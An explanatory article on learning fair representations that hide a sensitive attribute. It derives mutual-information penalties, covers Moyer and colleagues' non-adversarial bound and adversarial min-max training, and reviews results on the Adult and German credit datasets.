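# Learning representations that hide a sensitive attribute: mutual information penalties and whether adversarial training is needed

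## What a fair representation is and how mutual information measures what it reveals

A fair representation is an encoding of personal data from which nobody can work out a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender, race or age group. Banks, employers and courts use machine learning to help make decisions about loans, job interviews and sentences, and a model fitted to past decisions tends to repeat the discrimination in them. One remedy is to change the data before fitting a model. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each person's record x into a vector z, the representation. The vector should keep what is useful in x and lose what x reveals about the sensitive attribute c. Methods differ mainly in how they measure the link between z and c and how they weaken it during training.

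### Who encodes and who decides

The scheme is meant for cases where the decision-makers would not be trusted with c. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning*, divide the work among three parties. A data producer, such as a credit bureau, sees c and encodes the records. A data user, such as a bank, receives only z, adds its own labels y (for example, who defaulted) and trains any predictor it likes. A data regulator, such as a government authority, oversees the arrangement. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, a review of the field, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) instead have the regulator encode the data, so it can check how strongly z still correlates with c before releasing it. The encoding party doesn't need to know y, so one representation can serve several users who want to predict different things.

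If the regulator can trust the bank with c, the bank can more simply build fairness into its own classifier. McNamara and colleagues prove that learning a representation first never improves the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and can worsen it. They conclude that fair representations are instead useful for limiting what an untrusted user can do. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, describe two such users, an indifferent vendor who cares only about accuracy and an adversarial vendor who sets out to discriminate. A representation that limits discrimination by the adversarial vendor also limits it by the indifferent one, who will discriminate no more than a vendor trying to do so.

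### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting c from the table and releasing the rest does not hide c, because other columns carry the same information. In the United States, a postcode is a good guide to ethnicity. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes redlining, in which lenders used an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race or class. A predictor without access to race can reproduce redlining even if nobody intends it, because if race helps to predict the historical labels, postcode will help too.

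Deleting the proxy as well may lead a model to form another from the remaining columns. The Adult census table, a standard test set in this field, has a "relationship" column with values such as husband and wife, which *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) points out directly reveal marital status. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a decision tree retrained on Adult without that column. The tree's predictions as a whole had little association with marital status, but one rule within the tree, which combined age (31 or under), sex and capital loss, was still a fairly strong proxy.

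Many columns together can reveal the sensitive attribute even if none of them is a good proxy alone. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which correlate slightly with being female. One such signal is nearly useless for guessing gender, but a browsing history contains enough of them to make a fairly accurate guess possible. An encoder therefore has to work on all the columns jointly.

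### Measuring what z reveals

Entropy measures uncertainty. For an attribute c with probabilities p(c) it is

H(c) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

in bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(c|z) is the uncertainty about c that remains, on average, for someone who knows z.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions p and q over the same outcomes a:

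KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

It is never negative and is zero only when p and q are identical. Swapping p and q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Mutual information follows from either quantity:

I(z;c) = H(c) − H(c|z) = KL[p(z,c) ‖ p(z)p(c)]

The mutual information I(z;c) can be written as a difference of entropies, which is the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about c. It can also be written as a divergence, which measures how far the joint distribution p(z,c) is from p(z)p(c), the joint distribution z and c would have if they were independent. I(z;c) is therefore zero exactly when z and c are independent. A representation is called invariant if it meets this condition or comes close to it.

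A small example gives a feeling for the scale. Take two groups of equal size and an encoder that outputs a single binary digit, with P(z=1|c=1) = 0.6 and P(z=1|c=0) = 0.4. The joint probabilities are:

| | z = 1 | z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| c = 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The best guess is that c equals z, which is right 60% of the time whether z is 0 or 1. Seeing z reduces the uncertainty about c from 1 bit to 0.971 bits, the entropy of a 60/40 coin. The mutual information is this reduction, about 0.029 bits.

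A representation that reveals this little can still lead to very unequal decisions. A bank that lends whenever z = 1 would accept 60% of one group and 40% of the other, a ratio of two thirds, which would fail the "80 percent rule" that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applies to hiring. The information is small despite the large gap because, in this symmetric case, it grows roughly with the square of the gap. Halving the gap to 10 points reduces I(z;c) to about 0.007 bits, a quarter of its previous value.

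Mutual information is attractive for fairness because any decision ŷ that a user computes from z alone satisfies the data processing inequality, I(ŷ;c) ≤ I(z;c). The inequality holds because the information that z and ŷ together carry about c equals both I(z;c) + I(ŷ;c|z) and I(ŷ;c) + I(z;c|ŷ). The term I(ŷ;c|z) is zero, since ŷ depends only on z and perhaps some random noise, and I(z;c|ŷ) cannot be negative. A limit on I(z;c) therefore also limits the information about c in any decision computed from z, whatever the user's skill or intent. This assumes that the user has no other source of information about the same people.

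### Two criteria for fair decisions

Statistical parity requires the favourable decision at the same rate in both groups:

P(ŷ=1|c=1) = P(ŷ=1|c=0)

The absolute difference between the two sides is the statistical parity gap, 0.2 for the bank above. Parity means that ŷ and c are independent, so by the data processing inequality an exactly invariant z guarantees it. For a z that is only nearly invariant, McNamara and colleagues proved a ceiling in their 2017 paper. When c is binary, no decision based on z can have a parity gap larger than

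1 − h / max(P(c=1), P(c=0))

where h is the probability, at most one half, whose binary entropy equals H(c|z). In the example h is 0.4, and the ceiling is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. The bank's rule is already the worst that anyone could do with that z. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, build their definition of fairness on the same worst case: an encoder is ε-fair if no downstream model, on any task, has a parity gap above ε.

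Equalised odds compares only people with the same true label:

P(ŷ=1|y,c=1) = P(ŷ=1|y,c=0), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Under equalised odds, the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. When the groups differ in how often y = 1, a perfect predictor, with ŷ = y for everyone, satisfies equalised odds but violates parity. For a representation, equalised odds corresponds to z and c being independent among people who share a label, or I(z;c|y) = 0. Most of the methods here penalise I(z;c) and so aim at parity, but work on the conditional version continues, for instance in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025).

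### Encoders, autoencoders and the bottleneck

A deterministic encoder always gives the same z for the same x, while a stochastic encoder outputs a distribution q(z|x), usually a Gaussian, and draws z from it. In the Gaussian case, z = g(x) + ε, where g is a neural network and ε is random noise whose spread the network also learns. Writing z this way, known as the reparameterisation trick, lets gradients pass through the draw to the network's weights. The noise also affects what z can hide, because when the distributions of two people overlap, a given z could have come from either. If a deterministic encoder never maps two different records to the same z, it only relabels them, and Cerrato and colleagues prove that I(z;c) then equals I(x;c).

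The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, pairs a stochastic encoder with a decoder p(x|z) that reconstructs the record. Its loss for one record is

KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)] − E[log p(x|z)]

where the expectation runs over z drawn from q(z|x), and p(z) is a fixed prior, typically a standard Gaussian. The reconstruction term is small when z allows the decoder to give the true x a high probability. The KL term penalises encodings that stray from the prior. The loss with its sign reversed is a lower bound on log p(x), the likelihood of the data, which is itself intractable. Averaged over the data, the KL term is in turn an upper bound on I(x;z), the total information that the representation keeps about the record.

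Tishby, Pereira and Bialek's information bottleneck (1999) trains an encoder to maximise I(z;y) − β I(x;z), so that z predicts the label y while holding as little information as possible about the record x. The weight β sets the penalty for each bit that z keeps about x. The bottleneck discards information that does not help to predict y, but it does not single out the sensitive attribute c. If gender helps to predict income, a bottleneck trained on income may therefore keep it.

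### The common objective and why nobody can compute it

Adding a price for c gives the objective from which Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, start:

minimise L + λ I(z;c)

L is the task loss, which may be the error in predicting y, the loss of a variational autoencoder, or a bottleneck loss. The weight λ sets how much task performance to give up for less information about c. A soft penalty is useful in practice because strict independence can greatly reduce predictive performance, as *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* notes. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a hard limit. It maximises I(x;z|c), the useful information beyond c, subject to I(z;c) < ε, so that the user states the permitted leakage instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Soft penalties of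 this general kind remain in use; *MIFair* (2026) adds one to an ordinary classifier's loss and estimates it from small batches of training data.

The difficulty is in the term I(z;c) itself. Written out for an encoder it is

I(z;c) = E[log q(z|c) − log q(z)]

The encoder gives q(z|x), the distribution of z for one person. But q(z) is the average of q(z|x) over the whole population, which is an integral over an unknown distribution of x, and q(z|c) is the same average within one group. Replacing the population with the N training records turns q(z) into a mixture of N Gaussians, and the expected logarithm of such a mixture has no closed form. Counting how often each z occurs worked in the two-group example because z had two possible values, but a vector of, say, 30 real numbers almost never occurs twice. Using H(c|z) instead requires q(c|z), and Song and colleagues point out that this also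 needs an integral over x. The encoder also changes at every training step, so any estimate is soon out of date.

Every method therefore replaces I(z;c) with something computable, often a variational bound. Whether the bound is upper or lower matters. *FairEnc* (2026), a paper on glaucoma detection models, points out that minimizing a lower bound need not reduce the true mutual information.

### From prototypes to neural encoders

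Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) were the first to learn such an encoding from data, in *Learning Fair Representations*. Dwork and colleagues had already proposed that an impartial party should map individuals to representations for vendors to use, but their scheme required a predefined measure of how similar two people are and had no procedure for people outside the original data. Zemel and colleagues learned both the mapping and part of the similarity measure.

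Their encoder assigns each record to one of K prototypes, which are points in the same space as the data. The probability of prototype k is proportional to exp(−d(x,v_k)), where d(x,v_k) is the distance from the record to the prototype, so closer prototypes are more likely. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses: the squared error in reconstructing x from the prototypes, the error in predicting y, and a fairness loss. To compute the fairness loss, they find the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities of being assigned to each prototype, then add up these differences. Because z has only K values, training doesn't require an estimate of mutual information. If the averages match for every prototype, z is independent of c, and if they nearly match, I(z;c) is small.

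On Adult, with gender as c, the largest difference on any prototype in the test data was 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues also fitted a linear predictor of age to a representation they had trained for predicting income. Its accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a linear predictor on the raw data, and its parity gap between men and women was more than 97% smaller.

The parity figure applies to a prototype drawn at random, but in the reuse experiment the predictor received the K probabilities themselves. Two groups can have the same average probabilities but differ in how those probabilities vary around the average, and a nonlinear classifier could detect that difference. Zemel and colleagues tested for remaining gender information only with a linear predictor, and acknowledged that the result was specific to that method.

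They also hoped for richer encodings than a handful of prototypes, and neural networks soon provided them. In 2015 Edwards and Storkey trained an encoder against an adversary, a second network that predicts c from z, and Xie and colleagues developed this approach further in 2017. Also in 2015, Louizos and colleagues introduced the Variational Fair Autoencoder, which penalises differences between the groups' distributions of z.

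### The two datasets that recur

Much of the evidence comes from two small tabular datasets, which *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. One of them, Adult, has 48,842 records from 1994 US census data, or 45,222 after researchers drop those with missing values. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute c is usually gender. About a quarter of the people earn more than that, so a model that always predicts "no" is right about 75% of the time. Men make up 67% of the records, so a classifier that predicts gender from z with 67% accuracy may have learned nothing about gender from z.

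The German credit dataset covers 1,000 bank customers from 1973 to 1975, of whom 700 are labelled good credit risks and 300 bad. The sensitive attribute is usually age, split at 25. Le Quy and colleagues count 190 customers aged 25 or younger, and 42.1% of them are labelled bad, against 27.2% of the older customers. The dataset is so small that narrow differences between methods are weak evidence. With a test set of 300 records, an accuracy of around 70% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points.

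Moyer and colleagues argue that directly minimising an upper bound on I(z;c) makes the adversary unnecessary, and that adversarial training is sometimes counterproductive. Song and colleagues keep an adversary because the upper bound they can compute without one also restricts the useful information in z, while a well-trained adversary approximates I(z;c) more closely.

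## The case for minimising mutual information directly

I(z;c) cannot exceed I(z;x), the total information that a representation keeps about a record, because everything z holds about c comes from x. But a penalty on I(z;x) discourages keeping harmless details as much as it discourages keeping gender. Moyer and colleagues subtract the harmless part to get an upper bound on I(z;c) that ordinary gradient descent can reduce, without training a second network against the encoder.

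### Deriving the bound

There are two ways to split the information that x and c together carry about z:

I(z;x) + I(z;c|x) = I(z;c) + I(z;x|c)

The encoder sees only x. For someone who knows x, learning c therefore adds nothing about z, so I(z;c|x) is zero and

I(z;c) = I(z;x) − I(z;x|c)

The term I(z;x|c) is the information that z gives about the record to someone who already knows c. Subtracting it from the total leaves what z reveals about c. Written with entropies, it is H(x|c) − H(x|z,c), which gives

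I(z;c) = I(z;x) + H(x|z,c) − H(x|c)

So far everything is exact. The difficulty is now in H(x|z,c), the uncertainty about the record that remains for someone who has both z and c. Computing it requires the true distribution of x given z and c, which nobody has. Moyer and colleagues replace that distribution with a conditional decoder p(x|z,c), a network that receives z and c and tries to reconstruct x. Coding data with the wrong distribution never takes fewer bits on average than coding it with the right one, so

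H(x|z,c) ≤ −E[log p(x|z,c)]

for any decoder at all. The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence from the true distribution to the decoder's. Substituting this inequality, and writing I(z;x) as an average divergence, produces the bound:

I(z;c) ≤ E KL[q(z|x) ‖ q(z)] − E[log p(x|z,c)] − H(x|c)

The first term measures compression and is small when the encodings of different people look alike. The second is the reconstruction error. The third, H(x|c), depends only on the data, so we can ignore it during training, but not knowing its value makes it harder to certify how much a finished representation leaks.

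The main advantage of this bound is that it is an upper bound on I(z;c), so the true value cannot exceed it. The familiar variational bounds on mutual information, such as the one a classifier gives for I(z;y), are lower bounds, which suit quantities that training should increase. An adversary's loss also gives a lower bound on I(z;c).

### Why supplying c to the decoder drives it out of z

The compression term penalises every bit of information in z. Better reconstruction offsets part of that penalty, but only for bits that the decoder doesn't already have. Since the decoder receives c as an input, a bit about c in z adds as much penalty as any other bit without improving reconstruction.

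Consider a record made of two independent fair coin flips, c and u. Here H(x|c) is 1 bit, since someone who knows c still has u to guess. With the best possible decoder, four encoders give these values, in bits:

| z contains | Compression term | Reconstruction error | Bound on I(z;c) | True I(z;c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and u | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
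| nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is exact in every row. It has the same value for an encoder that keeps u and one that keeps nothing, because the penalty is the same for all representations that hide c. The incentive to keep u therefore has to come from the task loss.

A weak decoder upsets this balance. Suppose it cannot recover u from z and always assigns probability 1/2 to each value. The third encoder's reconstruction error then rises from 0 to 1 bit, which raises the bound to 1 bit as well, although z still reveals nothing about c. Training would then favour the encoder that keeps nothing. With a poor decoder, the penalty still applies to information about c, but it also applies to information unrelated to c.

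The bound's tightness depends on how closely the decoder matches the true distribution of x given z and c. *Notes on Non-adversarial Invariance*, a tutorial Moyer wrote after the paper, describes the bound as being as tight as the conditional decoder's error, with equality under perfect reconstruction. Equality does not require perfect reconstruction, though. An encoder that keeps nothing reconstructs badly, yet its bound is tight because the decoder makes the best possible guess from c alone.

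*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that if a deterministic encoder produces a z that is independent of c, and x can be reconstructed perfectly from z and c, then no other deterministic representation independent of c holds more information about x. For discrete data, the identity above gives a short argument. If z is independent of c, then I(z;x) equals I(z;x|c), which cannot exceed H(x|c), and exact reconstruction from z and c reaches that limit. In the coin example, u reaches this limit.

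### The autoencoder loss

Moyer and colleagues add their penalty to two existing models. The first is the variational autoencoder, for cases where the encoding party has no labels. They aim to maximise

E[log p(x|c)] − λ I(z;c)

The likelihood log p(x|c) has the same kind of lower bound as log p(x) in an ordinary autoencoder, with c added throughout:

log p(x|c) ≥ E[log p(x|z,c)] − KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z|c)]

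They then give every group the same prior, replacing p(z|c) with p(z). They call this "a willful model misspecification", since the codes of an arbitrary encoder probably do depend on c. But independence is what they want, so they build it into the prior. Adding λ times the bound on I(z;c), without its constant, gives the loss for one record:

KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)] + λ KL[q(z|x) ‖ q(z)] − (1+λ) E[log p(x|z,c)]

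The first divergence pulls each encoding towards the fixed prior, and the second towards the population's average encoding. Reconstruction has weight 1+λ because it appears in both the likelihood and the penalty.

Setting λ to zero leaves an autoencoder with a conditional decoder, which had a precedent in Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*. Even this simpler loss discourages leakage. Its average over the data equals

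I(z;c) + KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)] + decoder gap + H(x|c)

where the decoder gap is the divergence from the true distribution of x given z and c to the decoder's. So a conditional autoencoder already penalises I(z;c) with a weight of one, and the new penalty raises the weight to 1+λ. Moyer credits the success of the Variational Fair Autoencoder to this combination of compression and conditional reconstruction.

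Louizos and colleagues warned that z could still depend on c, particularly when c is correlated with the label, so they added a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy to the combination. It compares the two groups' averages of many functions of z, and with a suitable kernel it is zero only if z has the same distribution in both groups. Their results on the Heritage Health data, 147,473 patient records with age as c, support the warning. Without the added penalty, both a linear classifier and a nonlinear one (a random forest) predicted age from z better than chance, and with it only the random forest did. Evidently, either a weight of one on I(z;c) was too small there or training didn't come close to minimising the loss.

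The divergence that Moyer and colleagues use does not, by itself, have the same minima as the discrepancy penalty, although they state that the minima are equivalent and describe the discrepancy penalty as somewhat ad hoc. KL[q(z|x) ‖ q(z)] is zero for every record only when z does not depend on the record, whereas the discrepancy is zero whenever the groups' distributions of z match. The divergence must be combined with the reconstruction term to target c specifically.

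### The supervised loss

An encoder trained without labels may discard what a later user needs. Louizos and colleagues point out that when c and y are correlated, removing c this way can leave a representation that is close to random with respect to y. The second model of Moyer and colleagues therefore starts from the information bottleneck and maximises

I(z;y) − β I(x;z) − λ I(z;c)

Applying the bound to the last term adds a second charge for I(x;z), which merges with the first. With a predictor p(y|z) in place of I(z;y), the loss to minimise is

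−E[log p(y|z)] + (β+λ) KL[q(z|x) ‖ q(z)] − λ E[log p(x|z,c)]

The predictor gives a lower bound on I(z;y), up to the constant H(y), which is the right kind of bound for a term that training should increase. Training updates the encoder, the predictor and the conditional decoder together to reduce the same loss. The decoder is there only to keep the compression term from discarding everything, so a user who only needs to predict y can drop it after training.

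The encoder also doesn't need c after training. Moyer and colleagues present this as a practical advantage where collecting c is expensive or sharing it is legally inadvisable. They compare their method against the Variational Fair Autoencoder and the adversarially trained model of Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*. Both of those encoders take c as an input alongside x, so they need the sensitive attribute of every new person they encode.

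### Estimating the compression term

Both losses contain KL[q(z|x) ‖ q(z)], and with it the intractable average q(z). Moyer and colleagues estimate the divergence in two stages. They first replace the population with the current training batch of b records, which turns q(z) into a mixture of b Gaussians. They then avoid the mixture by comparing x with each record x′ in the batch separately. In its sound form, the approximation is an average:

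KL[q(z|x) ‖ q(z)] ≈ (1/b) Σ KL[q(z|x) ‖ q(z|x′)]

Each divergence on the right is between two Gaussians and has a closed form. If the coordinates of z have independent noise, with means μ and variances σ² for x, and μ′ and σ′² for x′, it is

½ Σ [ log(σ′²/σ²) + (σ² + (μ−μ′)²)/σ′² − 1 ]

summed over the coordinates. Every record meets every other, so the cost is of order b². A batch of 128 requires 16,384 divergences, which matrix operations compute quickly.

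The pairwise average is never smaller than the divergence from the batch mixture, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, and it can be much larger. Suppose that, in a single coordinate, people's means follow a Gaussian with four times the standard deviation of the encoder's noise. Then I(z;x) is ½ log 17, about 1.4 nats, while the average pairwise divergence between different people is 16 nats. The approximation therefore penalises well-separated encodings far more than their information content warrants, and it may remove useful detail along with c.

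The formula printed in the 2018 conference proceedings sums the pairwise divergences instead of averaging them, adds b−1 times the entropy of q(z|x), and subtracts log b. This expression is not an upper bound. If the encoder gives every record the same Gaussian, z carries no information, and the true divergence and all the pairwise ones are zero. But the entropy of a Gaussian falls without limit as it narrows, so the printed expression can fall below zero. An encoder could lower this loss just by reducing its noise, without making z more invariant.

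*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) keeps the decomposition of I(z;c) but avoids the pairwise step. It uses the divergence of each encoding from a standard Gaussian prior, KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)], which has a closed form and needs no comparison between records. The average of this divergence over records is an upper bound on I(z;x). The bound exceeds I(z;x) by the divergence from the prior of q(z), the distribution of all encodings taken together, so it is tight when q(z) is close to the prior.

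The parts of the method thus have different standing:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Dropping what c adds about z beyond x | Exact, if the encoder sees only x |
| Replacing the true distribution of x with a decoder | Upper bound on I(z;c) |
| Ignoring the entropy of x given c | No effect on training, but the bound's value becomes unknown |
| Replacing I(z;y) with a predictor | Lower bound on a term to maximise, again up to a constant |
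| Giving every group the same prior | Modelling choice |
| Replacing the population with a batch | Approximation |
| Averaging the pairwise divergences | Upper bound on the divergence from the batch mixture |
| Summing them with the extra terms of 2018 | Neither an upper nor a lower bound in general |

Moyer's example code in the tutorial departs a little further from the formulas. It measures reconstruction by squared error, sets λ to 1 and weights the divergence from the prior by 0.1 instead of 1. These choices are common with autoencoders, but the resulting loss is only useful for training and can't be used to measure leakage.

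### Results on Adult and German

Moyer and colleagues tested their method on Adult, with gender as c, and on the German credit data, with age as c. For comparison, they retrained the Variational Fair Autoencoder and the adversarial encoder of Xie and colleagues. Every method produced a 30-dimensional z. The encoders and decoders had one hidden layer, with 64 units in Moyer and colleagues' method. They used a held-out validation set for tuning.

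Post-hoc probes measured leakage. These are new classifiers trained to predict c from z after the encoder's training has ended. The four probes ranged from logistic regression to a network with three hidden layers of 64 units. The adversarial encoder was also tested against new probes, not only against the adversary it had trained with. This is a harder test, since an encoder may learn to defeat only that adversary.

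Accuracy on the held-out test data was as follows:

| Method | Adult: probe accuracy on c | Adult: accuracy on y | German: probe accuracy on c | German: accuracy on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority | 0.675 | 0.752 | 0.725 | 0.695 |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.717 | 0.720 |
| Adversarial encoder | 0.888 | 0.831 | 0.811 | 0.695 |
| Information penalty | 0.675 | 0.844 | 0.698 | 0.710 |

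For the probe columns lower is better, and for the label columns higher is better.

On Adult, the probe predicted gender no better than a constant guess of "male", and label accuracy was the highest of the three methods. The probe result is weaker evidence that z hides gender than it looks, because a probe that had learned nothing would also score exactly 0.675. Even a perfect probe can score the majority rate when z is informative about gender. For example, if z split people into two equal groups, one 85% male and the other 50% male, no strategy would beat guessing "male" for everyone, which would be right 67.5% of the time, although z would hold about 0.1 bits of information about gender.

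The two earlier methods clearly leak gender. Always guessing "male" is wrong for 32.5% of people. The probe makes about 64% fewer errors than that with the Variational Fair Autoencoder's z and 66% fewer with the adversarial encoder's. These error rates also give a lower bound on I(z;c), because a predictor can only be this accurate if z carries enough information about gender. Gender has an entropy of 0.91 bits in this test, and z must carry at least 0.39 bits of it for the Variational Fair Autoencoder and 0.40 for the adversarial encoder. The lower bound for the information penalty is zero, though a better probe could raise any of the three.

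The new method therefore has by far the lowest measured leakage on Adult. Its label accuracy is about the same as the Variational Fair Autoencoder's, only 0.2 points higher, and it beats the adversarial encoder on both leakage and accuracy. These results support a claim of better performance on Adult, but they do not prove that the representation is invariant. The comparison also includes only one setting per method. Because λ trades accuracy for invariance, the comparison cannot show which method would be better at another level of leakage.

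On German, the new method's probe accuracy differs clearly from the adversarial encoder's but hardly from the Variational Fair Autoencoder's. Both non-adversarial methods score below the majority rate, as would be expected if z were uninformative or the probe had overfitted a few hundred records. The label accuracies range from 0.695 to 0.720, a spread smaller than the standard error for a typical test set taken from these 1,000 customers. Moyer and colleagues call the methods roughly equivalent on this dataset. If the age split is at 25, as it usually is, about 81% of the customers fall in the older group, but the table gives a majority rate of 72.5%. Either the split was different or the test set was unrepresentative.

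The 2018 paper also compares two-dimensional projections of z for the first 1,000 people in the Adult test set. All three methods produce regions that contain only the majority group. The two earlier methods also produce regions that contain only the minority group, but the new one does not. The comparison was evidently sensitive to details of training and evaluation. According to a footnote, previous drafts showed severely distorted codes for the adversarial encoder because its training had failed to converge, and the acknowledgements thank Ishaan Gulrajani for finding a bug in the evaluation code.

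### Swapping the attribute in images

The conditional decoder can also produce versions of an input with different values of c. Moyer and colleagues trained the autoencoder on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the identity of the digit as c. If z holds no information about which digit was written, it should hold only style, and the decoder should be able to draw any digit in that style. They encoded an image of one digit and decoded its z ten times, with a different value of c each time. Slant and stroke thickness carried over well, but some styles failed to transfer, usually between curved and straight digits.

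The tutorial's version uses a 16-dimensional z. Moyer sees no trace of the original digit in the altered images but calls some of the 2s and 9s questionable. The demonstration confirms that the decoder takes the digit from c. It is weaker evidence that z contains no information about the original digit, because a decoder given the correct c throughout training can learn to ignore any such information, even if a probe could still find it.

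### The adversarial baseline that did not replicate

Xie and colleagues had reported much better results for their method. A classifier trained to predict c from the representation had accuracy close to the majority rate on all three of their fairness datasets, and label accuracy was 0.844 on Adult and 0.744 on German. When Moyer and colleagues reran the method, a probe predicted gender from the representation with 0.888 accuracy, and label accuracy fell to 0.831 on Adult and 0.695 on German. The German figure equals the majority rate, so the retrained predictor was no more accurate there than always guessing the most common label.

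The leakage results disagree partly because the probes differ. Xie and colleagues used logistic regression, which detects only linear traces of c, while the rerun used networks with up to three hidden layers. Xie and colleagues' encoder is also deterministic, so it may have hidden c from a linear classifier without removing it. Moyer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unintentionally built a stronger probe, but they expect the ranking of the methods to stay roughly the same as probes improve.

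Their second explanation concerns the adversarial training itself. The adversary trained with the encoder predicted c badly, which made the encoder look successful, but a new probe then predicted c easily. They suggest that the pair had become stuck in a local minimum, where a poor adversary gave the encoder a poor training signal, and they propose training the adversary longer as a remedy.

The setups also differed in other ways, which makes it hard to identify the cause of the discrepancy. Xie and colleagues used batches of 16, while the rerun used 128. They name age as the sensitive attribute on Adult and gender on German, the reverse of the later paper's choice. Moyer and colleagues suspect that this description is a mistake, because the earlier papers cite the experimental scheme of Zemel and colleagues, which specifies gender for Adult. Louizos and colleagues provide some support for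 this, since they also name age in their text but colour the points in their Adult plots by male and female.

Moyer and colleagues had somewhat more success reproducing the Variational Fair Autoencoder. They matched the leakage measured with logistic regression in the original paper, but not the figures that Xie and colleagues reported for the method. Its label accuracy on Adult was 0.813 in Xie and colleagues' comparison and 0.842 in the rerun. This three-point difference, for nominally the same method, is larger than any difference in label accuracy between methods in the rerun on Adult. The results are therefore good evidence that these particular adversarial encoders leaked, but much weaker evidence about what a well-tuned adversary could achieve.

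### Objections and concessions

The conference's three reviewers disagreed about Moyer and colleagues' paper. One found no original ideas, since variational approximations of mutual information were already established and adding one to an autoencoder did not seem new. Another found the departure from adversarial training refreshing and considered the upper bound the main contribution, calling it elegant and general. The individual components were already familiar, and Louizos and colleagues had combined several of them. The derivation added a reason for the combination to work and a way to strengthen it by raising λ.

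That favourable reviewer still found the results not always convincing and gave German as the example. The remaining reviewer thought the theory good but saw the reliance on Gaussian encoders as the paper's biggest drawback, because the approximation of the compression term appears to need them. Moyer partly answers this in the tutorial by noting that the bound makes no assumption about the distribution q(z|x), so it holds for other kinds of noise and even for encoders that are not neural networks. The objection still applies to the computation, because an encoder without a closed form for the pairwise divergences needs a different estimate of I(z;x).

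Neither reply addresses the difficulty of reconstruction. To hide one attribute, the supervised method has to model the whole record x, even if the user only wants to predict y. This takes little extra work for a table with a few dozen columns. For photographs or text it may be harder than the original task, and a decoder that reconstructs x poorly makes the bound loose. Gupta and colleagues identify the quality of the generative model as the bottleneck of such methods, and replace the decoder with an estimate based on comparing records, which needs no reconstruction. The decoder in Moyer's tutorial appends c to z at the input, which Moyer calls a weak and naive way to supply c. An alternative is to feed c into every layer.

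Moyer and colleagues call adversarial training "unnecessary and sometimes counter-productive" in their abstract, but their discussion is milder. They grant that an adversary trained to its optimum can do as well as the direct penalty, and that the approach is intuitively simple and allows more nuanced tuning. They object that it adds a second optimisation problem, which may go wrong. They state that their results do not make adversarial training strictly worse in practice, and they expect an adversary to be easier to train than a decoder in some cases.

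The tutorial goes further and recommends always trying the adversarial setup. According to Moyer, compression with a conditional decoder will induce invariance where an autoencoder works well, but an adversary is the better tool where reconstruction fails or takes too many resources, provided the adversary gets enough training.

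## The case for training against an adversary

Adversarial training needs a model of only the sensitive attribute c, which is often a single yes-or-no fact, while the direct penalty needs a model of the whole record x.

### From mutual information to a min-max objective

The derivation starts from the entropy form of the mutual information:

I(z;c) = H(c) − H(c|z)

H(c) depends only on the population, so an encoder can lower I(z;c) only by raising H(c|z). A classifier can measure this remaining uncertainty. Let r(c|z) be the probability that a classifier assigns to the true value of c after receiving z. Its average log loss is

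−E[log r(c|z)] = H(c|z) + E KL[q(c|z) ‖ r(c|z)]

where q(c|z) is the true distribution of c given z. The divergence is never negative, so H(c|z) is the smallest loss that any classifier can reach. It reaches that loss when its probabilities are exactly right. Therefore

I(z;c) = H(c) + max_r E[log r(c|z)]

Substituting this into the common objective L + λ I(z;c) and dropping the constant H(c) gives

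min over the encoder, max over r: L + λ E[log r(c|z)]

The adversary is a classifier r that learns to predict c, while the encoder learns to make r's loss large. Xie and colleagues prove that the best adversary for a fixed encoder outputs q(c|z), so the encoder's objective contains only conditional entropies. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus, 2018) derives the same objective explicitly from a mutual information penalty.

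In the earlier bank example, the best adversary assigns 60% probability to the group that is more likely given z, which gives the correct leakage of 0.029 bits. An adversary that assigns only 55% gives an estimate of 0.022 bits. An imperfect adversary always underestimates the leakage, because its estimate is a lower bound.

Xie and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. If c is irrelevant to y, the encoder can discard c and predict y as well as before, or better. If c helps to predict y, as gender helps to predict income, the two goals compete and λ sets the balance between them. Their face recognition experiment is an example of the first case, where c is the lighting of a photograph and y is the person's identity. Identity accuracy was 0.89, against 0.85 for the Variational Fair Autoencoder. Accuracy in predicting the lighting fell from 0.96 on the raw images to 0.57, which is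 still far from invariance, since random guessing among the five lighting conditions would score 0.20.

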